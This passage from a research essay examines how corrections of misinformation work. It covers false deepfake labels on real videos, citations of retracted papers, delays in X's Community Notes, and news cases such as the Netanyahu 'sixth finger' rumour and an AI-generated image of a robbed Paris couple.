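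The false warning made people trust the accurate article less. It also made them worse at remembering the speeches, which they had watched themselves. Correct answers fell by about eight percentage points on nine of the questions and by about five on the other eleven, though only the first drop was statistically clear. Warned readers chose "none of the answers are correct" for about 15% of the questions, roughly twice as often as unwarned readers. They had started to reject true details because the discredited article also contained them.

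Although the false warning damaged a good source, warned readers of the accurate article still remembered more than people who had read only a vague one, and they trusted the recording itself as much as before. The memory test came right after the warning, so these readers had probably set the details aside rather than forgotten them. Weeks later, they may have forgotten them. A viewer who dismissed a genuine confession may learn a month later that it was real and have only a vague idea of what the official said. Showing the video again when the warning is withdrawn would be an easy precaution.

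### The experiment that would settle it

The missing test needs a genuine video of a real but little-known person, as in the Dutch study, so that viewers start with few opinions about the person and don't have to reason about a fictional character. Researchers would randomly assign people to six groups.

| Group | Watches the video | Reads that it is a deepfake | Reads afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
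| No video | No | No | Nothing |
| No label | Yes | No | Nothing |
| False label | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Bare withdrawal | Yes | Yes | The label was wrong |
| Fuller correction | Yes | Yes | The label was wrong, with the original file and a second recording |
| Confirmation only | Yes | No | The video is authentic |

Let *A* be the average belief in the event among people who watched the video without a label, *L* the average among those left with the false label, and *W* the average after a withdrawal. The share of the lost belief that the withdrawal restores is

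(*W* − *L*) / (*A* − *L*).

If belief in the official's bribe averages 5 without a label, 3 with the false label and 4 after the label is withdrawn, the withdrawal has reversed half of the drop caused by the label. Comparison with the group that never watches the video shows how much belief the video added, and therefore how much the label could undo. The Dutch study could not measure this for the Green Deal.

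The group that only reads a confirmation is needed because *A* may not be the right target. Many people now suspect real videos without any prompting, so telling them that a video is real could raise belief above the level in the unlabelled group, and a withdrawal also tells them this. If a withdrawal brings belief back to exactly 5, it may have undone all of the label's effect, or it may have undone half and made up the rest by reassuring viewers who would have been wary anyway. Comparing the withdrawal with the confirmation alone would help distinguish these two possibilities.

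Researchers should ask participants whether the video is authentic, whether the event happened, what they think of the person in it, and whether they believe the withdrawal. They could also ask what participants think of whoever published the video. Calling a video a deepfake accuses somebody of forgery, as the false fact-check accused the climate lobby, and Cohen and colleagues found that accusations can still affect opinions of the accused after being refuted.

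Different people should answer immediately, after a week and after a month, because anyone who answers the same question three times may repeat their first answer. This makes the experiment large. In the Dutch pretest, the deepfake accusation lowered credibility by about 0.6 points, and ratings in the main study had a standard deviation of 1.42. If withdrawing the accusation restored half of the loss, the effect would therefore be about *d* = 0.2. Researchers need roughly 350 to 400 people in each group at each time point to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. In the Dutch study, the group that never read a fact-check had only about 80 people.

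The month's delay raises an ethical difficulty, since some participants would spend it believing a lie about a real person. A harmless subject would help, and so would a shorter delay for the group that never reads a withdrawal. A much easier test would use the explanation that researchers already have to give participants at the end of any experiment with false labels. Half of the participants could rate the video just before the explanation and the other half just after it. This would test only an unusually good correction, because it would come from the people who invented the label. If belief in the video failed to recover even then, a platform's brief notice would be unlikely to do better.

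The same experiment could also test the opposite mistake, using a fake video that participants first read is authentic and later learn is a deepfake. To compare the two mistakes, the researchers would have to choose videos that people find equally believable at the start. Otherwise, participants would have to change one belief more than the other, which could look like a difference in how well they correct the two mistakes.

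## Whether corrections reach the people who saw the original

In the experiments described so far, the researchers made sure participants saw the correction. Outside the laboratory, many people see a false claim but never see the correction. The best records of this come from science, where later papers cite retracted ones, and from the social media platform X, where researchers can track a post before and after a correction appears under it.

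### Retracted scientific papers

Journals retract papers that readers should no longer rely on, usually because of error or misconduct. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, counted 62,735 retracted papers in the 30 October 2026 copy of the database kept by Retraction Watch, a website that follows retractions. Journals issued the first notice for 13,210 of these in 2023, more than in any earlier year.

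Even in science, researchers can miss or ignore corrections, although retraction notices are public and permanent and researchers are supposed to check their sources. Chan, Jones and Albarracín report in *Countering False Beliefs* that other papers have cited a trial of omega-3 supplements for lung disease 52 times since its retraction, and only two of those citations mention the retraction.

Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, took a random sample of 397 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier and found that 53% had been cited a year or more after retraction. The median number of such citations was one, but one paper received 637. The share is higher in some fields. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* reports that 462 of 515 retracted papers (90%) on brain and nervous-system tumours were cited after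 retraction.

Retraction reduces citations. Mohasel Arjomandi compared 11,788 retracted papers with other papers from the same journals and years. In each of the five years before retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the others. That ratio fell to 0.66 in the first year after retraction and 0.47 in the second. If the retracted papers would otherwise have kept their lead, retraction cut their citations by nearly two thirds in that second year.

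Authors who still cite retracted papers seldom mention the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after the year of its retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction, and authors cited the papers in much the same way as before they were retracted.

Notorious papers are an exception. Hsiao and Schneider describe an earlier study of citations to Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking a childhood vaccine to autism, which *The Lancet* partly retracted in 2004 and fully in 2010. From 2005 to 2010, 38% of citations mentioned the retraction, compared with 72% from 2011 to 2018. More of the citing authors probably learned of the retraction from news coverage than from the journal's notice.

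The number of articles that cite retracted work is also growing, partly because there are now many more retracted papers to cite. Cabanac and Weber-Boer, in *Postretraction References in Biomedical and Clinical Sciences*, found 674 articles from 2005 that cited already retracted work and 13,927 from 2024. This number grew about 21-fold, while the total number of articles in these fields less than tripled.

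### Copies without the notice

Journals usually mark the original paper when they retract it. In *Integrity in Radiation Oncology Research*, 93.5% of 108 retracted papers carried a retraction watermark. But a scientist who downloaded the paper before its retraction has an unmarked copy, and one who learned of the finding from another article may never open the original.

Copies of retracted papers are often not marked as retracted. Gracia searched peS2o, a collection of scientific papers that developers use to train language models, and estimated that it contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction.

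Review articles spread retracted findings further because they summarise many papers for readers who won't read each one. In Mohasel Arjomandi's study of biomedical papers from 2015 to 2023, reviews made up 12% of the papers that cited no retracted paper but 70% of those that cited five or more. Some of these reviews may have been published before the retractions, but people who read them today still see the findings without the retraction notices.

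Even a careful reader may miss a retraction when an article takes information from the retracted paper secondhand. Hsiao and Schneider summarise a study that followed one retracted paper through two generations of citations. After the retraction, 35 articles described its methods or results, and another 161 articles cited those 35. Of the 161, 23 relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it, so a reader who looked up every reference in them would not have found the retraction.

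False claims on social media also spread without their corrections. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) matched corrected posts on X with posts making the same claims on Bluesky, where X's corrections do not appear. Within X, copied images are less of a problem because the platform now automatically adds an existing correction to other posts that contain the same image.

### Why corrections on X arrive late

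X calls its corrections Community Notes. Volunteers write a note about a post they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the note. X shows it to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta has adopted the same method for Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

Most community notes never appear. Laprevotte's *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that X published about 11% of the notes that volunteers wrote between November 2025 and August 2026 (91,670 of 857,256). Meta has published 6% of its notes. Some notes also disappear after they are published because later ratings go against them. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), this happened to 30.2% of the 43,782 notes that X displayed between November 2022 and July 2024.

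Laprevotte's analysis explains why even good notes can wait a long time. X's main algorithm gives a note a score of roughly

*r* × *k* / (*k* + 9),

where *k* is the number of ratings and *r* is how much more helpful raters found the note, on average, than their usual habits and views would predict. The note needs a score of at least 0.40. If *r* is 0.6, it needs 18 ratings, and if *r* is 0.5, it needs 36. This protects against a few friends voting a bad note through, but it also holds back good notes that few people have rated. Of about 530,000 unpublished notes that met the algorithm's other requirements, a third had good enough ratings and simply needed more of them.

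Many notes never get those ratings. Among the older notes in that third, 44% received no more ratings from established raters after the first day. The shortage is getting worse. *Community Notes Across Platforms* reports that volunteers submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, while ratings per note fell by 35%.

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) measured how long notes took to appear on X posts written between October 2022 and June 2024. The median delay was 18.1 hours and the average was 61.4 hours. The posts received half of their first 36 hours' reposts within about six hours. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found a similar median delay of 15.3 hours. Professional fact-checkers are often slower. Laprevotte cites a study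 of the 2022 US midterm elections in which the median fact-check came four days after the false story first appeared.

AI-generated videos take longer to get a note than genuine videos with false captions. In the data that Chrysidis and colleagues collected, half of the AI-generated videos had no note after 11.3 hours, compared with 9.1 hours for the miscaptioned ones. For images, the figures were 11.7 and 9.4 hours. But once someone had written a note, raters agreed more often on AI-generated videos (36% of posts) than on miscaptioned ones (30%). Chrysidis and colleagues suggest this is because AI-generated videos still contain visible flaws that raters can check for themselves, though these flaws may not last as generators improve.

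The longer wait matters because AI-generated items also attract more attention. They were 56% more common among the most popular 1% of image posts than among all image posts, and 25% more common among the most popular videos.

### What changes once a note appears

To measure a note's effect, researchers have to estimate how the post would have spread without it. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, of which 6,757 received a published note. They compared each post that received a note with a weighted average of posts that had spread in the same way before the note appeared, but whose own proposed notes X never published. The table shows the difference 48 hours after the note appeared.

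| Measure | Change in growth after the note | Change in the post's total |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

People who see a note are much less likely to share the post, but most sharing happens before the note appears. Chuai and colleagues found the same pattern using a different method, with 62.0% fewer reposts after the note appeared but only 15.3% fewer overall.

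Notes seem to work at least as well on images and videos as on text. Slaughter and colleagues found that a note cut later reposts by 50.7% for posts with a single image, 45.6% for posts with a single video, and 37.9% for text-only posts. Notes flagging an image or video as altered were among those with the largest effects. These comparisons show only associations, because posts with images differ from text posts in other ways.

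Speed made a much larger difference. Notes that appeared within 12 hours reduced a post's total reposts by 24.9%, while those that took more than 47 hours reduced them by 0.1%. The slowest notes may have drawn attention to old posts, which gained 13.6% more new views than expected. Chuai and colleagues estimate that if every note had appeared two hours after its post, total reposts would have fallen by 53.1%.

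Chuai and colleagues also found that a published note roughly doubled the odds that the author deleted the post. Deletion stops the false claim from spreading further through that post, but it also removes the note, so people who saw the post earlier won't find the correction if they return to it.

### A perfect correction that arrives late

Even a note that convinced everyone who read it would have come too late for most views, based on figures from Slaughter and colleagues. Posts with a note averaged 2.73 million views two days after it appeared, and would have had an estimated 2.89 million without it. The difference of about 160,000 was 13.5% of the views the posts would otherwise have gained after the note. Without the note, they would therefore have gained about 1.18 million views in those two days (160,000 ÷ 0.135); with it, they gained about 1.02 million. The other 1.71 million views,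 or 63% of the total, came before the note.

Suppose that each view is a different person and that everyone who sees the post without a note believes it. Even a note that convinced everyone who saw it would leave 1.71 million people misled, unless they saw the post again or heard about the correction elsewhere. That is 41% fewer than the 2.89 million who would have believed the post without any note.

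Real corrections are less persuasive than this. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second bribery experiment, about 37% of the deepfake's effect on guilt ratings remained despite a specific warning. The next table applies that figure to the same views, counting a partly corrected viewer as a fraction of a misled one.

| Note | People misled | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.89 million | – |
| Perfect, at the actual time | 1.71 million | 41% |
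| As persuasive as the warning, at the actual time | 2.09 million | 28% |
| As persuasive as the warning, from the first view | 1.07 million | 63% |

Making the late note perfect would raise the reduction from 28% to 41%. Showing the imperfect note from the start would raise it to 63%, even if the note didn't change the number of views. Nobody can attach a note before the first view, but the comparison suggests that platforms would gain more from faster notes than from better wording.

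The example uses averages, which a few very popular posts can dominate, so the share for a typical post may differ. The share also depends on whether researchers count likes, reposts or views. By the same calculation, about 81% of likes and 85% of reposts come before the note, close to the roughly 80% of engagement that Laprevotte cites from earlier research. Views continue for longer, so a late note reaches a larger share of a post's audience than the repost figures suggest.

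### What these records cannot show

None of these studies measured belief. Slaughter and colleagues point out that people who still believe a post may stop liking and reposting it once it has a note, because they don't want to support it publicly. Others may repost a fake to make fun of it. Citations are just as ambiguous, since a scientist can cite a retracted paper for its method while doubting its results, or stop citing a paper because a newer one has replaced it. The fall in reposts is good evidence that notes slow the spread of false posts, but weaker evidence that they change people's minds.

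Items that attract corrections also tend to get more attention than those that don't. In the data from Chuai and colleagues, posts with a published note received a median of 432 reposts in 36 hours, compared with 258 for posts whose notes X did not publish. Retracted papers had also been cited more than comparable papers before their retraction, perhaps because popular work gets more scrutiny. These records omit false posts that nobody notices and flawed papers that nobody checks.

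The comparison posts are another weakness, because X may have left a note unpublished because the post was accurate, and accurate posts may spread differently from false ones. Slaughter and colleagues repeated their analysis using only comparison posts whose notes had scored well, and their conclusions did not change. The estimated effect on posts with notes is therefore fairly convincing, but it is weak evidence of how notes would affect the many misleading posts that never get one.

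These studies also do not report separately on notes confirming that a video is real after someone has called it AI-generated. Such notes may be less likely to reach people. The accusation often appears in comments under the video, and a note on one comment will not reach people who read only other comments. Viewers who have dismissed a video as fake also have little reason to return to it, so they may never see a note added later.

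## Documented cases from the news

Journalists and fact-checkers who follow a single image or video often record what people said when they saw a correction, which counts of reposts and citations leave out. Their reports are also the main evidence on what happens when many people call real footage fake and someone then tries to prove it is real.

### Netanyahu and the sixth finger

The most fully documented case is that of Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, early in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Rumours of his death were spreading before anyone counted fingers to look for signs of AI. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) traces the rumours to 9 March, when people claimed that Iranian missiles had killed Netanyahu's brother. On 11 March Netanyahu missed a military cabinet meeting, and someone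 posted a video, probably AI-generated, of a man who looked like him lying on a heap of rubble.

On 12 March Prime Minister Netanyahu gave a press conference, the first since the war began. In a blurry screenshot, his right hand seemed to have six fingers. In *What's real anymore?*, a report for the news agency AFP, Chopra (2026) writes that one X post about the extra finger drew nearly five million views. In *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, Chowdhury (2026) sets out the reasoning behind such posts: six fingers meant the video was AI-generated, and an AI-generated video meant Netanyahu was dead. Neither inference is sound, because by 2026 the best generators had largely stopped producing extra fingers, and a government might fake a speech by a leader who was ill or in hiding.

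Tuquero (2026) corrected the claim within a day in *No, Netanyahu didn't have six fingers during his press conference*, pointing readers to the full recording, in which both hands have five fingers throughout and Netanyahu talks with reporters over a video link. Light on the palm had made part of it look like a finger. Anyone could check the recording in a minute, but on the same day Grok, the chatbot built into X, told a user that the hand "clearly shows six fingers" and called this a classic sign of AI.

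Netanyahu posted three more videos over the next few days, and social media users found supposed flaws in all of them.

| Date | Video | Supposed sign of AI | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Press conference | A sixth finger | Light on the palm, in a low-quality copy |
| 15 March | Ordering coffee in a café | The coffee never goes down; a screen shows the year 2024 | Video compression; sharper copies show 2026 |
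| 16 March | Greeting people outdoors | A ring disappears | Compression or dropped frames |
| 17 March | Walking with the US ambassador | The ears differ from those in old photographs | – |

Fact-checkers and experts most closely examined the café clip, in which Netanyahu jokes about the rumours and holds up both hands for the camera. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *Netanyahu denies death rumours in social media clip* that the café published its own photographs of the visit. Tuquero compared the room with a video from September 2025 and found the same beams and shelves. Chowdhury's outlet, the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, sent the clip to the human rights organisation WITNESS, which passed it to three independent teams of experts. None of the teams found significant evidence of AI manipulation, and neither did the detection company GetReal Security. Two researchers at Northwestern University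 got mixed results from their analysis but confirmed that the screen showed 2026.

People who believed the clip was fake could also cite results from automated tools. One detection tool rated it "96.9 percent AI-generated". Grok gave contradictory answers, some of which wrongly called the clip a deepfake and listed "static coffee levels, unnatural lip sync" among the signs. On 16 March the Tasnim News Agency, which Iran's Revolutionary Guards run, published an article calling the video fake, with a screenshot of a detector's result. Chowdhury also reports that a Community Note on the outdoor video called it fake because of the disappearing ring. X requires raters with different views to agree on a note, but this doesn't prevent such errors, since people of any politics can misread a compressed video.

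Tal Hagin, an analyst who investigates such footage, told BOOM that people did not reconsider when someone showed them that the sixth finger was an illusion. They moved on to another supposed clue without mentioning the mistake. Chowdhury concludes that the more evidence Netanyahu produced, the fewer people believed it, but the reports don't establish that. They show new objections after every video, which could have come from a shrinking group of people.

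A false post from months later gives a rough idea of how the rumour ended. Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show Attack On Netanyahu In October 2026* (2026) debunks a viral video that supposedly showed someone attacking Netanyahu on 28 October, the day after an election. The footage was of a Bulgarian politician in 2013. The claim makes sense only to people who think Netanyahu survived March. They may not be the people who shared the six-finger screenshot, but the death rumour had at least not become the common view among those who spread false stories about him.

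### Why further videos proved so little

A new video from Prime Minister Netanyahu's own account was weak evidence that he was alive for a viewer who already suspected a cover-up, because an office hiding his death would also post one. Suppose such a viewer puts the chance of a cover-up at 20%. If a convincing video is only 1.1 times as likely from a living prime minister as from a cover-up, it lowers that chance to about 18.5%. Now suppose that the café's photographs and account of the visit are ten times as likely if Netanyahu is alive, because a cover-up would have to recruit the café. They would lower the chance further, to about 2%.

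By this reasoning, a doubter could reasonably dismiss the second, third and fourth videos. Dismissing the café, the reporters on the video link and the American ambassador is harder to defend, because the theory then has to expand to include them all. Hagin told Euronews that a fake this good would have needed a more advanced AI model than any known at the time, and that nobody had shown that Netanyahu's team had one.

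Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) notes that the group's researchers had previously found an Israeli-backed campaign that used AI-generated videos to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government. Viewers who knew about that campaign had a fair reason to be suspicious of official Israeli video at first, but not to believe the claim about a sixth finger.

The correction also had little chance of reaching some of the audience. According to Mediaweek, Iranian state media broadcast some of the theories during an internet blackout that left many citizens with no other source. Their continued belief is therefore not evidence of how well fact-checks persuade people.

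### The president and the window

Public figures sometimes dismiss real footage. On Monday 1 September 2025 a video spread that showed someone throwing a black bag and a long white object out of an upper window of the White House. The next day a White House official gave TIME a statement implying that the video was real and showed a contractor doing "regular maintenance". Hours after that statement, President Donald Trump told reporters that the video was "probably AI-generated", as Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune*.

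The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that Trump then said, "If something happens that’s really bad, maybe I’ll have to just blame ..." Schiff and colleagues tested this tactic in their experiments on the liar's dividend. The White House did not answer a question about the discrepancy, which left two incompatible official accounts of the same clip. So little was at stake that few viewers can have had a strong reason to believe either account. The episode is better evidence that the excuse is easy to make than that it works.

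Social media users also make the same accusation without a politician's help. During the Iran war, Chopra reports, users falsely accused *The New York Times* and other news organisations of publishing AI-generated pictures, including one of a large crowd in Tehran celebrating the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei. That claim suited opponents of Iran's government, just as the Netanyahu rumour suited its supporters. In July 2026, an X user claimed that police footage of a transgender student's arrest in Florida was fake. Payne (2026), in *Video Of Trans Florida Student Is NOT Fake, AI-Generated Or Staged*, traced the footage to a University of Central Florida police body camera, which had recorded the encounter in February 2025.

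### A video whose authenticity stopped being disputed

In one American case, people argued only briefly about whether footage was real. On 24 January 2026, federal immigration officers in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse. Four days later, the media company The News Movement published footage its reporters had taken on 13 January. It showed Pretti shouting at federal agents, spitting on their vehicle and kicking out a tail light before an agent pushed him to the ground.

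Some viewers said the video was AI-generated, pointing to glitches in the lighting and in Pretti's movements, LatestLY reports. Grok again supported this claim, with several replies stating that the footage "appears to be AI-generated or altered", according to NBC News' *AI-altered photos and videos of Minneapolis shootings blur reality*.

Confirmation followed quickly. Mediaite's *BBC Confirms Authenticity of Viral Video* reports that the BBC used a facial recognition tool, which found a 97% match with Pretti. This helps rule out a lookalike but does little to rule out AI, because a good deepfake of Pretti would match Pretti's face too. There was stronger evidence from two other sources. A witness had filmed the same confrontation, and NBC News verified that recording as well. Pretti's family also confirmed that the man was Pretti, and a person familiar with the matter told the Associated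 Press, in a report carried by Fortune (2026), that Pretti had told them about the incident.

Both sides then treated the video as real and argued about what it meant. The president's eldest son posted it with the sarcastic comment "Just a peaceful legal observer". The family's lawyer, Steve Schleicher, said it showed agents assaulting Pretti and that nothing from a week earlier could justify the killing. Snopes' *Real videos show confrontation between Alex Pretti and federal officers* cites confirmation from the family and the lawyer as part of its evidence.

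Of these cases, this one comes closest to a successful correction of a false "fake" claim, although it doesn't show whether individual doubters changed their minds. It may have gone better than the Netanyahu case partly because Pretti's family had nothing to gain from confirming the video. His critics were using it against him, so the family's confirmation was hard to explain unless it was true. Netanyahu's office would have insisted that he was alive whether or not he was. This fits Ecker and Antonio's finding that a corrector's trustworthiness matters more than expertise.

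### A fabricated burial after a real strike

On the first day of the Iran war, missiles struck a school in the Iranian city of Minab. An image of people leaning over rows of body bags then spread, supposedly showing parents burying their children. Zarah Sultana, a British member of parliament, was among those who shared it.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact concluded that the image was fake. It consulted Siwei Lyu, a digital forensics specialist, who found identical portraits on several shrouds, smears where other faces should be, and more portraits on each body the further it was from the camera. The account behind the earliest copy Full Fact could find told the charity that it had "shared the AI-generated photo symbolically to reflect the scale of the tragedy".

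Full Fact distinguished the strike itself from the fake picture. Iranian authorities said 168 people had died, and satellite images showed several strikes and burn marks around a school in the city. Independent media had not yet been able to verify the details. State media had released genuine-looking photographs of the graves, but these did not match the fake.

An official Iranian account also posted a picture of a child's backpack covered in blood and dust, which AFP found was very likely AI-generated. Chopra writes that few people online seemed to mind, and one Reddit user commented, "Likely AI edited, but the meaning is real." The user accepted the correction about the image but saw no reason to change any other belief. This was at least partly right, since the children had died whether or not the picture was real.

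### The robbed couple in Paris

The image of an elderly couple in Paris differs from this kind of case in the evidence available apart from the picture, though it looks similar at first.

At about 20:54 on 17 October 2026, during violent protests, Dominique Rizet, a police and justice consultant for the French news channel BFMTV, said on air, citing police information, that attackers had robbed a couple in their eighties and left them almost naked in the Place de la République. Within two hours the story was the most discussed subject on X, according to *Rumeur ou drame avéré* (Leduc, 2026), and police unions and public figures were repeating it. It was easy to believe on a day with about 1,800 arrests across France and about 1,500 looted or damaged shops.

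The earliest copy of the picture found in Maldita.es' *No, esta imagen de una pareja de ancianos semidesnudos* (2026) was posted at 12:28 on 18 October, more than 15 hours after the broadcast. It showed the couple in their underwear, and it also contained heads without bodies and a hand with four fingers. Google's detection tool found a SynthID watermark, which Google developed and several companies' generators now embed. A second, larger version carried the watermark from OpenAI's tools. Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (2026) confirmed the OpenAI result with OpenAI's verification tool on 19 October. That day, a post on X from the day before was still presenting the picture as a photograph.

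No one has confirmed the robbery either. When journalists at the newspaper *Libération* asked about it on 18 October, Rizet said the information had come from a police source at 20:47, during the broadcast, but did not respond to their request for confirmation. Leduc reports that neither the police nor the prosecutors had a complaint on record and that the Paris rescue services had not gone to the square to help such a couple. This doesn't prove that nothing happened, since the victims might have gone home without telling anyone, but the lack of a complaint or rescue call-out is surprising for a public attack on two people in their eighties.

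Corrections of the image continued for at least ten days. Theodosiou (2026) published one, *Image of elderly couple robbed during Paris protests is AI-generated*, for the fact-checking network MedDMO on 28 October. The picture may still have been fooling people by then, or it may only have taken time to reach a new audience.

### When a fake shows something true

People who defend such images usually say that the event was real, or that the picture expresses something real, so it hardly matters how it was made. The two cases show when this defense is a good reason to keep believing in the event. That depends on how likely the event is if the picture is fake, which is the important number in the formula from the second section.

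A hypothetical viewer is 90% sure at first that the picture is authentic, but only 10% sure after a fact-check. The other figures here are again invented.

| | Event likely if the picture is real | Event likely if it is fake | Belief before the fact-check | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minab strike | 99% | 97% | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| Paris robbery | 95% | 25% | 88% | 32% |

The viewer should still believe in the Minab strike almost as firmly as before, because satellite images and other reports support it. The viewer should believe in the Paris robbery much less than before, because the only remaining evidence for it is one anonymous police message.

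The Paris picture could also lead viewers to count the same evidence twice. Someone who heard the story on television and then saw the picture would seem to have two sources. But the timing suggests that someone generated the picture to illustrate the broadcast. If so, it added no information about the robbery, and viewers who learn it was generated should reconsider how reliable the broadcast was.

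The defence is much weaker as an excuse for posting the fake. A person who only wants a symbol loses nothing by labelling it as one. A drawing of a burial can express grief without readers mistaking it for a record of the event. Huo (2024), in *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season*, quotes the art historian Ara Merjian making the same comparison, that a fake picture of Taylor Swift endorsing Trump would have caused no scandal as a comic. An unlabelled photorealistic image persuades partly because people take it as evidence.

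Fakes of real events can also do harm even when their captions are true. People who want to deny the event can cite the fake as evidence that it didn't happen. Viewers can also pick up wrong details. Someone who rightly believes that children died in Minab may still remember rows of portraits that mourners never laid there.

### People who kept the post up

The same defence appeared in the United States after Hurricane Helene in 2024, where people reacted differently to one correction. In early October, an image of a crying girl holding a puppy in a boat drew millions of views on X. Many people shared it as proof that the Biden administration was failing the hurricane's victims. Users noticed malformed limbs and blurring, and X added a Community Note describing the image as probably AI-generated.

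Mike Lee, a Republican senator from Utah, deleted the post, but Amy Kremer, who represented Georgia on the Republican National Committee, left one up. Kremer had first written that the picture was "seared into my mind", according to Digital Camera World's *Politicians distraught over AI image of child and puppy*. After people pointed out that it was fake, Kremer replied: "I don’t know where this photo came from and honestly, it doesn’t matter." Kremer added that it was "emblematic of the trauma and pain people are living through".

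That sentence replaces a disputed claim with one that nobody disputes. The hurricane had certainly traumatised people, but the political question was whether the government had failed them, and a picture of an invented girl is not evidence either way. 404 Media described a group of people who shared the image knowing it was AI-generated and did not care, because it captured a mood that was politically useful to them. A better-worded correction would make no difference to them, since they already know the image is AI-generated.

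Lee's deletion shows that the senator no longer wanted to be seen sharing the image, but it doesn't show what Lee thought of the relief effort. The television journalist Chris Cuomo left a clearer record after falling for a fake clip of the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. "That was a deepfake (but it really does sound like you)," Cuomo wrote to her, as The Daily Beast reported, and went on to press her about Hamas. Cuomo accepted that the clip was fake but apparently thought no differently of Ocasio-Cortez. Huo mentions two studies with conflicting findings on how common this is. In one, fact-checks changed how Australians felt about their politicians, while in the other, fact-checks of Trump corrected Americans' beliefs about individual facts without changing their views of Trump.

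Officials have also used the excuse that an image was a joke. In January 2026 Kristi Noem, the US homeland security secretary, posted a photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong looking calm during her arrest. About half an hour later the White House posted a version in which Levy Armstrong appears to be crying, and Vice President JD Vance reposted it. When CBS News asked whether someone had altered the photograph, the White House press office pointed to a post by its spokesman Kaelan Dorr, who called the image a meme and wrote that "the memes will continue". Once the people responsible stop defending an image as real, a fact-check has no claim of theirs left to refute, but it can still help viewers who believed the tears were real.

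### Tracing a fake and proving that something is real

Investigators could often show that something was fake with one good piece of evidence: a watermark in the Paris case, an admission by the account with the earliest known copy in the Minab burial case, and the original photograph in the Levy Armstrong case. The original photograph was especially useful because Google's detection tool gave inconsistent results. The Intercept (2026) reported that the tool first indicated that Google's AI had altered the crying image and later that the image was authentic.

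A watermark can show that a video is AI-generated, but the lack of one does little to prove that a video is real, since not every generator adds them. Someone defending a real video has to answer each supposed flaw separately, and critics can always look for more in other frames. If the defender offers new footage as proof, critics can call that fake too. Sam Gregory, the director of WITNESS, told BOOM that human rights groups have started to verify their documentation of conflicts in advance, because they assume that somebody will call any damaging footage AI-generated.

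The difference is one of degree. The Pretti footage shows that independent witnesses can settle the matter, and the café's photographs should have settled it for anyone willing to consider them. Evidence from outside the disputed recording works best because calling the recording AI-generated doesn't automatically discredit that evidence. Tracing a fake can also be slow. Chopra describes an AI video of the Burj Khalifa, Dubai's tallest tower, collapsing. After 20 hours it had ten million views and no Community Note, and when a note appeared a few hours later, it had more than 12 million.

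Among people who resisted correction, those who had called a real video fake looked for another flaw and still concluded that it was fake, while those who had shared a fake could admit that it was one but keep the political point. The first group's mistake is easier to detect because they continue to say something false about the video. A sharer who says "the meaning is real" may still believe something well supported, as in Minab, or a rumour, as in Paris.

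### Why these cases can't give a success rate

News organisations report on corrections that fail in striking ways, because a rumour that ends after one fact-check is less newsworthy. By 1 April 2026, AFP alone had published more than 500 debunks about the Middle East war, and between a fifth and a quarter of them involved AI. Only a few of those 100 or more corrections, such as those of the Netanyahu videos, became known for failing. The coverage doesn't show whether the others worked or failed just as badly.

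In the same week, posts on X claimed that Itamar Ben-Gvir, an Israeli minister, had died. Late on 10 March he replied "I'm alive", with an insult for those who had claimed otherwise, according to EBU Spotlight's *False claims of assassinations and fires*. This rumour was smaller than the one about Prime Minister Netanyahu, which produced a week of videos and rebuttals and is now a standard example. Anyone collecting cases from the headlines would therefore find the Netanyahu rumour long before the one about Ben-Gvir.

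The people quoted are also an unrepresentative sample of viewers. Journalists quote posts, and viewers who accept a correction seldom post about it. If ten million people had seen the six-finger claim and 99% of them had accepted the fact-check, 100,000 would still have doubted it, enough to fill the replies under a video. Posting a theory is also not a reliable sign of believing it, because some of the most vocal accounts had other motives. Iran-affiliated outlets wanted people to think the prime minister was dead, and X pays some users based on the engagement they attract.

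Large numbers can make this worse because they can be mistaken for survey results. Tuquero reports that the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March. Such a count can include repeated posts by one person, posts mocking the rumour, and sentences such as "there is no evidence that Netanyahu is dead". All Israel News' *The AI wars* states in its headline that millions continued to believe the reports of the prime minister's death. Millions of views are on record, but they don't measure how many people believed the reports.

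Even with an accurate count of believers, there would be nothing to compare it with. The rumour of Netanyahu's death was three days old when he gave the press conference, so some people who called the video fake already thought he was dead. They might have found another reason to call it fake if the light had fallen differently on his palm.

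## What labels and provenance records do to belief

A watermark exposed the Paris picture as AI-generated, whereas people defending real footage had to find witnesses and second recordings. Platforms, AI companies and camera makers want to make fakes easier to expose and real footage easier to defend by attaching visible labels, watermarks and signed provenance records to files. These tools give information about how a picture was made, but viewers often treat them as evidence of whether the accompanying claim is true.

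### How each tool works

A visible label is a short notice, such as "AI-generated", on a post or in its description. Creators can add labels, and platforms add others automatically, for example when a file comes from their own AI tools or contains standard provenance data.

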